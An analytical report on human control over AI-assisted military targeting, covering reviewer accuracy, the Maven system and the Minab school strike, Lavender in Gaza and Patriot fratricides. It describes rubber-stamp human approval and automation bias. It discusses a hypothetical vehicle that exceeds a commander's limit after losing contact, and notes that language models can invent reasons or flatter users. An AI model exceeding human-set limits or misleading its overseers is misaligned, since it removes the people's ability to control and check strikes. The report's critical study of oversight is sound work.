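| Wrong recommendations caught | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Strikes approved | 1,000 | 990 | 940 |
| Wrong strikes | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Share of strikes that are wrong | 10% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| Total reviewing time | none | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |

With either reviewer in the loop, a government could truthfully say that a person approves every strike. But the hurried reviewer lowers the share of wrong strikes by less than one percentage point compared with having no reviewer.

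An outsider who saw only the approval rates, 99% and 94%, could not tell which reviewer was careful. If the software had made 10 mistakes instead of 100, a perfect reviewer would also have approved 99%. A large number of refusals is little evidence of care either. Someone who refuses every tenth recommendation without looking will, on average, catch 10 of the 100 wrong ones and block 90 of the 900 right ones. To judge a reviewer, a force needs to know how many wrong recommendations the person catches and how many right ones the person refuses. It can measure both by mixing recommendations already known to be right or wrong into an exercise. This test would also reveal automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which can persist even when reviewers have plenty of time.

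More time alone cannot make up for outdated information. Suppose the 40 errors the slower reviewer missed all came from old photographs. One shows a tank that has since driven off, and a bus is now parked in its place. The reviewer could study that photograph for ten hours without learning about the bus, but a new photograph might show it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) assign human control three functions: to prevent breaches of the law, to make accountability possible, and to ensure that a moral agent takes decisions affecting people's lives. The hurried reviewer is a sixth as effective a safeguard as the other. The hurried arrangement is also worse for accountability, even though both reviewers leave a name beside every strike. The hurried reviewer can be blamed for 90 wrong strikes they had little chance of preventing, when the responsibility should trace back to whoever allowed only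 twenty seconds.

None of these accounts establishes whether 60 out of 100 is enough. That would depend on what the other 40 strikes hit and whether a further check was feasible.

### Is the standard too vague, or too strict?

Critics have complained from the start that "meaningful human control" is vague. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in 2014 that many people had dropped the words "over individual attacks", so the phrase might refer to control over a weapon, its critical functions or each attack. A crew that can switch off an anti-missile gun controls the weapon but does not decide on each shot. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) still found no universally accepted definition and no place for the concept in existing humanitarian law.

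Article 36 itself calls the term a "placeholder", and argues in a 2016 paper that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until governments spelled out the elements. This answers people who prefer another adjective, but it doesn't help an officer who needs to know what to do. A better reply is that the law of war already relies on similarly vague terms. Nobody can give a number for when civilian harm becomes "excessive", but in some attacks it plainly is. Similarly, the person with the light bulb is plainly not in control, wherever the exact boundary lies.

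Another objection is that the standard would forbid useful weapons. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire at incoming missiles or rockets without approval for each shot, because people would be too slow. They also note that a duty to be able to abort every attack would outlaw the sling and stone, which is a fair criticism of the robot arms control committee's version. Article 36's original paper reported the argument that using such defences on ships is lawful because operators understand what the sensor reacts to and control where and for how long it runs, and it criticised British doctrine for not specifying how narrow those limits must be. On the open sea, a gun that reacts only to fast incoming objects can meet most of the six conditions before anyone switches it on, but the same gun beside a busy airport might not. The standard would thus restrict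 the use of many weapons without banning them, though some forces would have to strike more slowly or let a target go.

The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* questions whether part of the standard adds anything. The law of war already requires commanders to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects, and some supporters agree that the standard only helps people obey existing law. But compliance with that legal duty is usually tested after an attack, if at all, while conditions on time, information and training can be checked earlier, when a force buys the software and decides how many recommendations one person will handle.

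### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose the most ambitious alternative in *Meaningful Human Command*. They take meaningful human control to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They think this defeats the purpose of autonomy, because constant supervision slows the machine down and needs a radio link that an enemy can jam. Armed forces give their own junior officers more freedom through mission command, in which a commander explains an operation's purpose, intended result and limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat capable machines similarly, with a person keeping authority over the mission and responsibility for it.

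In their fictional example, which involves no weapon, an unmanned vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses the partly hidden one. The commander tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it is in a radio dead zone and the message does not get through, so it takes the detour without a reply. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

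Hepworth and colleagues present the episode as a success for disciplined initiative, but the machine also exceeded a limit that a person had set, because it could not reach that person. With a wounded soldier on board, waiting might have been worse. The equivalent for a weapon would be to attack something outside the approved area because nobody answered the radio, and in that case holding fire is nearly always safer. The comparison with junior officers also fails here, because an officer, unlike a machine, can face a court martial for going beyond an order, and knows it. Hepworth and colleagues concede that the mutual trust mission command relies on between people does not carry over to machines.

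The idea of control that Hepworth and colleagues argue against is also narrower than the one many of its supporters hold. According to an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that responds to such criticism, the earliest version of the idea never involved physical control over the weapon, and human control includes the processes and doctrines through which people manage war. A commander who understands the system, knows the area and sets firm limits can meet this standard without steering the weapon. If Hepworth and colleagues made those limits absolute for weapons, a machine that lost its radio link could still act, but only against the kinds of target, in the area and for the time that the commander had approved. That would be close to the ICRC's 2021 recommendations.

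## Maven Smart System from 2020 to the Iran war: approving targets at speed

When Google let its contract lapse, Colonel Cukor still had no "Google Earth for war". He called Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan, and flew out to pitch the idea. Manson told Hendrix that Palantir took some persuading, because it wanted to analyse the data and not just build a display for it. Over six months, in competition with other companies, the company developed a pilot that became the Maven Smart System. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, which he strongly disputes.

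In the American armed forces, intelligence staff find targets and operations staff strike them. Cukor spent much of his effort getting AI directly to operations staff, bypassing intelligence staff. The 2018 assurance had depended on the software having no link to a weapon. The new system is linked to weapons by a message that gives a firing unit its target. How much control people have over a strike now depends on what they do before that message is sent.

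### One target, from the satellite to the launcher

The system shows data from many sources on one digital map. In March 2026 Bateman and Manson put the number of feeds at about 179, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. The table follows the tank at the edge of the wood through the six steps the 18th Airborne Corps practised. It combines the workflow Probasco describes with the staff roles listed in *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation based largely on accounts from unnamed officials.

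| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Draws a yellow box around the tank | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
| Locate | Puts the tank on the map beside other data about the same spot | An analyst checks that it is still there |
| Filter | Outlines friendly forces and no-strike areas in blue | Targeting staff and lawyers judge whether it is a lawful target |
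| Prioritise | Lists it with the other candidates | An operator approves or rejects it and gives it a place in the order |
| Assign | Recommends a launcher or aircraft | The operator picks one, and a commander approves the strike |
| Fire | Sends the target data to the firing unit | The crew launches the weapon |

Before the tank appears, people also decide where to point the satellite, and Probasco reports that users select which algorithms to run on the data. After the strike, analysts study new images to assess the damage.

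By one count from 2024, Maven could perform four of the six steps. The count did not include a list, but judging by the functions in the table, the four are probably identifying, locating, prioritising and assigning. The software can show no-strike areas for the legal filter, but it cannot decide whether a farm lorry has become a military objective. "Perform" also overstates the software's role in the other four steps, because a person can still overrule it at each one.

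The table shows the full process, but nothing in the software guarantees that a different person carries out each human act, or that any of them takes long. When Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system at a Palantir conference in 2026, he described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click." Those three clicks could come after a lawyer has studied the case all morning, or they could be the only attention the target gets.

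The last people in the chain may know the least about the target. According to the U.S. Department of War, soldiers in a recent exercise practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while it received targeting data through Maven. A crew receiving targets this way can check that the coordinates have arrived correctly but cannot see for itself what is there. It is in much the same position as Ekelhof's F-16 pilot.

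Two armies can even divide the human acts between them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps sent people to Europe to help set up a targeting cell. The algorithms performed poorly in snow, so the team had companies retrain them overnight. According to Bateman and Manson, the Americans passed locations to the Ukrainians as "points of information", a phrase chosen to fall just short of the legal definition of a target. This let the Americans maintain that they had not selected a target. The Ukrainians had selected one, but they sometimes acted within seconds of the Americans finding something and can hardly have checked it in that time.

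### Scarlet Dragon and the 743 minutes

Most of the figures for Maven's speed come from Scarlet Dragon, the series of exercises in which the corps developed the system. In the first live exercise, in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open on the corps' base in North Carolina. The system passed the data to a Marine missile launcher, which hit the tank. According to the defence technology site C4ISRNET, Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, told a conference in August 2024 that this "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes and that a pass now took less than a minute.

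That is a drop from more than twelve hours to under a minute, but it measures only the time taken to pass on a target, not everything that goes into a strike. In remarks quoted by MeriTalk (2024), Cogbill said the exercise ran AI on the data to identify potential targets, then passed them digitally "to a shooter". The time saved did not necessarily come from human deliberation. Probasco describes an older process with many opportunities for error, in which staff collected data, sought permission and matched munitions by hand. If that work took up most of the 743 minutes, the faster system could leave a commander more time to examine the target.

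The exercise also made the judgement easy, because nobody lived next to the inflatable tank and everyone knew whose it was. In a war, a detector that labelled an inflatable tank as a tank would have mistaken a decoy for a real target.

Probasco's study contains the most quoted comparison of staff numbers. The corps' cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in American history. But the corps was running exercises, while the Iraq cell was fighting a war in which the enemy hid and civilians moved about.

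The corps' leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 20 hours of combined working time for every 1,000 decisions, or 72 seconds per target, shared among the analyst, the lawyer, the operator and everyone else who handled it.

### What the rates mean for the person approving

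A senior targeting officer interviewed for Manson's 2024 article on Maven estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it. That reduces the time for each decision from two minutes to 45 seconds. Two minutes was already short, though other people would normally have worked on the target before it reached him.

According to an excerpt from Manson's book, computer vision raised the number of targets the whole system could handle from under 100 a day to about 1,000, and adding large language models, the technology behind chatbots, raised it to 5,000. The next table converts these rates into time per target, assuming approvers work around the clock in shifts and share the targets equally.

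| Targets a day | One approver on duty | Ten on duty | Fifty on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes | 14 minutes |

At 5,000 targets a day, a single approver would have 17 seconds for each. Fifty approvers on duty would each have as long per target as a single approver had at 100 a day, but only if they did the same job in parallel and divided the targets among themselves. If every target goes to an analyst, then a lawyer, then a commander, adding the lawyer does not give the analyst any more time. In a force with fifty analysts and one commander, the commander would still have only 17 seconds per target, and commanders are harder to add than analysts because they need the authority to order a strike.

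Even if outsiders knew the correct number of approvers, they could not tell how careful those approvers were. An average of 86 seconds could mean that every target got 86 seconds, or that staff approved most targets with little review and spent an hour on each difficult one. Some targets have been on file for years, so the last approval may be quick because people checked the target long before, or because everyone assumes they did. None of the published rates comes with a count of the wrong targets that people caught.

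Probasco found better evidence of care in the corps' behaviour. When the weather changed, soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate and went back to the developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This suggests they understood something about when the software fails and felt free to reject it, which are two of the conditions for an approval to count. Faults were easier to notice and fix than they would be on the first day of a war, because the developers worked alongside the soldiers and exercises were frequent.

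### The war with Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bateman and Manson put the total at about 6,000 after ten days. By early April, Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, was reporting more than 12,000.

On the first day, strikes averaged one every 86 seconds or less. Planners had prepared many of the targets beforehand, so this rate doesn't measure how quickly people reviewed them. Others were dynamic targets, which move or appear during the fighting, so somebody has to do all the targeting work on the spot. Over the first ten days, strikes averaged about 600 a day. If the 5,000-a-day figure for the system's capacity is right, the campaign never came near it, and something other than software set the pace, such as the supply of aircraft, missiles or worthwhile targets.

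Manson cautioned Hendrix that the pace of the first day may not have been due to AI. But Central Command said that AI tools had cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. It did not name the tools, but Manson established separately that they included the Maven Smart System. Officials involved in a later Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that staff used to take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check how they fitted the aims of an operation. The Los Angeles Times reported that Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes before the attack on Iran.

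The system also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude, suggested and located targets and ranked them by importance. Manson, however, told Bateman that language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets the way computer vision does. Both accounts could be true, since ranking a target depends largely on reading what analysts have written about it. Stanley later said that a government version of Grok, a model from xAI, had helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

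An analyst can check a detector's yellow box against the image beneath it in a few seconds, but checking a language model's summary of forty intelligence reports requires reading the reports, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Manson also mentioned that these models produce false information and tend to give answers that match the user's view. An officer who asks why a compound is a good target may get a fluent answer that leaves out the reasons it is a bad one. There is no public evidence that this happened in Iran.

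### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Bloomberg's investigation put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, and called the strike the American targeting error that had killed the most children this century. The most detailed count comes from the prosecutor in Minab, who gave a final figure of 156 in early April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks it down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Iranian officials had earlier given figures between 168 and 180, but nobody had independently confirmed them, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*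 (2026).

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Builders put up a barrier and a separate entrance for the school in 2016, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays the New York Times. Commercial satellite images showed the separating walls by 2017 and, a year later, brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database planners use for targeting. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

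Central Command drew up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, ARY News reported in March. The old classification went into Maven along with the other candidates, and Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. The site then went through the usual stages of assessment, which have traditionally involved analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and a launch crew, so many people could have stopped the strike. No weapon fired without a human operator, consistent with the 2018 assurance.

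Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the cause was an accumulation of smaller decisions. The government had demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve them in planning. Such a review had become routine but was not compulsory, and it might not have caught the mistake.

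The officials also cited over-reliance on AI. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about a target, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

The error was in the intelligence before Maven received it. The reported findings do not include a computer-vision model mistaking the school for a barracks, or a language model inventing a reason to strike it. It is also unclear from the findings how much the software, rather than the staff using it, contributed to the site's inclusion among the first day's targets. The findings give AI a narrower role, in that some people trusted the system to make a check that, according to its maker, it was never responsible for making. This is an unusual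 form of automation bias, because people took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound.

Several conditions for a meaningful approval were missing. Some staff misunderstood what the system did. Information that contradicted the target file was in another database. Time was short, though more time would not have corrected an outdated file. In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

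The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in the strike at Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding but could support later cases in international courts. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

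### Whether more software would help

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. NDTV reported in June that several targeting experts hope for more such checks. They suggest, for example, that software could automatically compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person.

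Minab is a good argument for such a check. Software doesn't tire after hundreds of files, and it could have compared a database entry with a commercial image of a football pitch far faster than an analyst. The check would also have given the reviewers a second source independent of the first, which they lacked.

The argument against the check is that staff at Central Command already believed Maven would warn them, though it apparently did not at the time. Once it does, they will have more reason to believe this and may look even less themselves. The check will miss some cases, such as a clinic that opened last month and is on no public map. Whether the change saves lives overall depends on how many errors the software catches and how many errors people stop catching because of it. The check is worth having, but it is a weak reason to reduce the number of people who review civilian harm.

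### The Pentagon's statement and the testimony to Congress

In June 2026, when Bloomberg asked about the new targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official said the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". Nothing made public about Minab contradicts the claim about striking. The claim about selecting depends on what "select" means. If it means giving final approval, people selected the school. If it means picking a few sites out of thousands for someone to approve, software may do much of the selecting, and the official's statement would still be defensible because of the word "autonomously".

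On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body with one Democratic and one Republican co-chair, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

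The official and the witnesses can both be right. The official was describing who holds the authority to strike, and the witnesses were asking whether that person can use it well. At Minab, people had the authority, but they approved a description of the site that was about ten years out of date. The witnesses' warning fits that case better than the Pentagon's reassurance does, though the failure was due at least as much to old records and missing staff as to the speed of any software. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials, worried that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that faulty operations may have resulted (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

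The Pentagon's report on Minab could show what each reviewer saw and how long each one had. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has a similar aim. As of November 22, the Pentagon had still not publicly explained the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian article that draws on The Atlantic.

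## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza: brief human review of machine-made target lists

The school in Minab was on an American target list because of an old record about a building. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers said that software rated people and that officers approved strikes on some of them after reviewing them for about 20 seconds. The officers spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, a news site run by Israelis and Palestinians, and its sister publication Local Call. The Israeli military rejects their main claims.

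### The Gospel

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends places and equipment to attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) classes it as a decision-support system and lists buildings, bridges, tunnels and power installations among the things it evaluates. According to the Israeli military, an analyst receives each recommendation and decides whether to pass it on to forces in the field. Aviv Kohavi, who commanded the military until 2023, said its targeting division produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before that.

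The military has not published what data the Gospel uses. A review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the software had plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of non-targets, because analysts had discarded the intelligence on places they examined and ruled out.

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Several said that the army has a file on most potential targets in Gaza, including the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. That number doesn't show whether the target is real. One former official said that every building in Gaza has some connection to Hamas. If so, software that looks for connections will find them almost anywhere, and a correct match is weak evidence that a building is worth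 bombing. Another officer, in a passage reproduced on the BDS Movement's campaign site in *Everything is intentional*, said that a person looks over the targets before each attack but that the "emphasis is on quantity and not on quality."

### How Lavender rated people

Lavender produces a list of people. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, and had first-hand experience of using AI to find targets. They said Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

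The developers give the software data about known members. It learns which features they share and looks for those features in everyone else, giving a high rating to a person who has several of them. Possible features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. +972 Magazine took these examples from a 2021 book on how to build such a "target machine", whose pseudonymous author it identified as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The book does not mention Lavender, so the features Lavender actually uses may differ.

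Changing phones is poor evidence of militancy in a war. One officer pointed out that people in Gaza do it all the time, because they lose their phones or give them to a friend. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data also included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. Software that learns from rescue workers' calls will give high ratings to other people with similar phone use.

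A person becomes a target when their rating reaches a threshold set by an officer. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that on days when targets ran short "we attacked at a lower threshold". The list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but he said the number changed all the time, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative.

### What the reviewer checked

In earlier wars, an officer adding someone to the list of people to be killed had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior Hamas member and find out where he lived and when he was at home. The list held a few dozen names. After October 7, the officers said, the army decided to target every member of Hamas's armed wing this way, whatever his rank, and could no longer do the work by hand.

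About two weeks into the war, by their account, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was right in about 90% of cases. From then on, officers could adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone. For a suspected junior militant, they only had to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said this check took him about 20 seconds, that he did it dozens of times a day, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". An estimate of the expected civilian deaths came after that.

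This check could catch a mistake only when the person using the phone was a woman. If a militant had given his phone to his wife, the reviewer would hear a woman's voice and reject the target. If he had given it to his son or brother, the reviewer would hear a man and approve the strike. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

The army may have had time for longer reviews. Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which fifty analysts working twelve-hour days could finish in ten or eleven days. Ten minutes is still far less than the old procedure required, but it might have been enough to check who was carrying the phone. One officer who defended the practice said that the army did not want to spend manpower on junior militants and accepted the resulting errors.

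### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF called some claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and international law. It denied using any AI system to identify terrorists or predict who might be one. It said its information systems are "merely tools for analysts", who must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions in IDF directives.

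The statement also said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, and is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". A member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, and the IDF said its legal policy on this had not changed during the war.

In the rest of its reply, on harm to civilians, the IDF said that Hamas hides its fighters and weapons among civilians and uses civilians as human shields, while Israel strikes only military targets. It said that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that it does not attack if the harm would be excessive. It argued that commanders make this judgement on what they know before a strike, so the results do not show that they judged wrongly. It also said that it investigates exceptional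 incidents, that most of the munitions it uses in strikes are precision-guided, and that pilots can also drop unguided bombs with high precision. It rejected "outright" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Much of the IDF's reply describes what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if the army relaxed its directives in practice or if officers ignored them. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis of the two accounts in Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

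The officers and the IDF contradict each other on whether the military has software that predicts who is a militant, and the evidence on this point favours the officers. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that the army had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. He also said that people make the final decisions, which the IDF also says.

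The evidence for the 20-second figure is weaker. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the IDF opens its systems, though it suggests that the evidence points to speed rather than accuracy. The officers' dates are also hard to reconcile. They said the approval to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, yet one of them said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another remembered that, a few weeks in, the tracking lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. The officers may have served in different places and seen different things. But two of them defended the reliance on Lavender while describing how little they checked, and they had little reason to invent a damaging fact about a practice they approved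 of.

### What a 10% error rate would mean

If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list at its longest were marked in error, that is 3,700 people. This estimate applies the error rate from one sample to the whole list, so it is reliable only if the sample was typical. Even then, there would be some sampling error. If the staff checked 300 people, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

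The threshold matters more. Suppose that officers start with 37,000 names, of which 10% are wrong, as the earlier sample found. They then lower the threshold and add 10,000 names, of which 30% are wrong because the evidence against them is weaker. Now 6,700 of the 47,000 names are wrong, or 14%, and the sample understates the error rate. If officers instead took the sample at a low threshold and raised the threshold later, the sample would overstate the error rate.

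The figure of 3,700 also depends on what the people checking the sample counted as correct. According to the officers, they tested for affiliation with Hamas. If they used a definition as loose as the one in the training data, they would have counted some police officers and civil defence workers as correctly marked, even though the law protects them as civilians, and the real share of civilians on the list would be higher than 10%. The figure is also not a death toll, and nobody has published how many of the people on the list were killed.

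### The civilian deaths that people permitted

Lavender's errors explain only a small part of the civilian harm the officers described. Two of them said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the killing of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said the limit later fell to five, which made strikes difficult because whole families were at home, and then rose again. On several occasions the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander. An American general who helped run the campaign against the Islamic State said the usual limit for a strike on a low-level commander was zero civilian deaths, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15.

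One officer gave the example of a house containing a militant and ten civilians. Suppose Lavender marks 100 men, 10 of whom are not militants, and each man lives with ten civilians. If the army bombs every house and everyone inside dies, the strikes kill 1,010 civilians, made up of the 10 men marked by mistake and the 1,000 people who lived with the 100 marked men. Software that made no mistakes would spare the 110 people in the ten households with no militant. The other 900 civilians would still die, because people decided to attack the men at home and accept that number of deaths.

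The software still contributed to those 900 deaths, because without it the army could not have named tens of thousands of junior militants, and the limit would have applied to far fewer strikes. The officers said the fixed limit also saved time because nobody had to weigh each case. The IDF denies that it makes such assessments by category.

### Who chose the target

In these accounts, officers marked the houses and the air force bombed them, so no weapon fired without a human in the loop. *Stop Saying "AI"* reports Israel's position that a person must always approve lethal action. The table lists the steps as the officers described them.

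| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Who counts as a Hamas operative | People, through orders and the choice of training data |
| How each resident rates | Lavender |
| What rating makes a person a target | Officers, who lowered it when targets ran short |
| Whether this particular person is a target | Lavender, unless a reviewer found that she was a woman |
| When the person is at home | Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted an officer |
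| How many civilians may die | Commanders |
| Which bomb to use | People, who chose cheaper unguided bombs for junior targets |

People made most of the policy, but if the officers are right, the software largely chose the individual targets. The reviewer had no independent information about whether the man belonged to Hamas, and an approval counts as control only if the reviewer has such information. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly argues that Lavender lets operators defer to it and so leaves little room to contest its results. The tracking list could also grow without much thought. One officer said he once added about 1,200 people to it on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

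B. gave the best argument for leaving the choice to software when he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Anger does distort judgement, and nobody has published an error rate for the old manual procedure to compare with Lavender's. But the people who chose the threshold and the limits on civilian deaths had lived through the same attack, and several officers described the mood as vengeful. Lavender applied those choices and could not correct any that anger had distorted.

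### Official findings since 2024

A UN special committee on Israeli practices reported in November 2024 that soldiers were "reportedly authorizing strikes in a matter of seconds" (reproduced in Informed Comment, 2024). The word "reportedly" suggests that the committee was relaying others' accounts, so its report adds little independent evidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which risked breaches of the rule of distinction. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) quoted David Kovar, an AI specialist with Pentagon contracts, saying the Israelis "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to validate targets. In September 2025, Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to some of its cloud services after press reports that the unit had used phone calls gathered by mass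 surveillance to find bombing targets.

Also in September 2025, the UN Commission of Inquiry's *Legal analysis of the conduct of Israel in Gaza* (2025) concluded that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel denies. The commission cited a press report that by May 2025 Israeli intelligence had listed 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead, when about 53,000 Palestinians had been killed. It inferred that 83% of the dead were civilians. The share would be lower if Israel had also killed militants it could not identify. It does not measure Lavender's accuracy, because it includes people killed in every kind of attack and civilians killed alongside correctly chosen targets.

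The UN Commission of Inquiry's *The essence of childhood has been destroyed* (2026) reported that at least 20,179 children had been killed and accused Israeli forces of deliberately targeting children, including with snipers and small drones. Israel's foreign ministry called the report a "libelous sham", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Independent U.N.-commissioned experts accuse Israel of targeting Gaza children, repeat genocide claim* (2026). Israel answered none of the 13 requests for information or access that the commission had sent since October 2023, so investigators could not compare the officers' 20-second reviews with any records the military may hold.

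## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: people supervising an automatic weapon

The US Army uses Patriot batteries against aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode, a battery fires unless its crew stops it, whereas the officers who described Lavender had to approve a name before anyone attacked the person. During the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

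### How a battery decides to fire

A battery has a radar, launchers, and a control station where a crew watches the radar's tracks. Software classifies each track by signs such as its flight path and its reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal from the battery that a friendly aircraft should answer with the right code. If an object comes down towards the battery and does not answer, the software may label it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals.

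John Hawley is an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. His study *Patriot Wars* (Center for a New American Security, 2017) describes two modes for operating Patriot. Semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while automatic mode puts the human on the loop. An operator can still abort a missile in flight.

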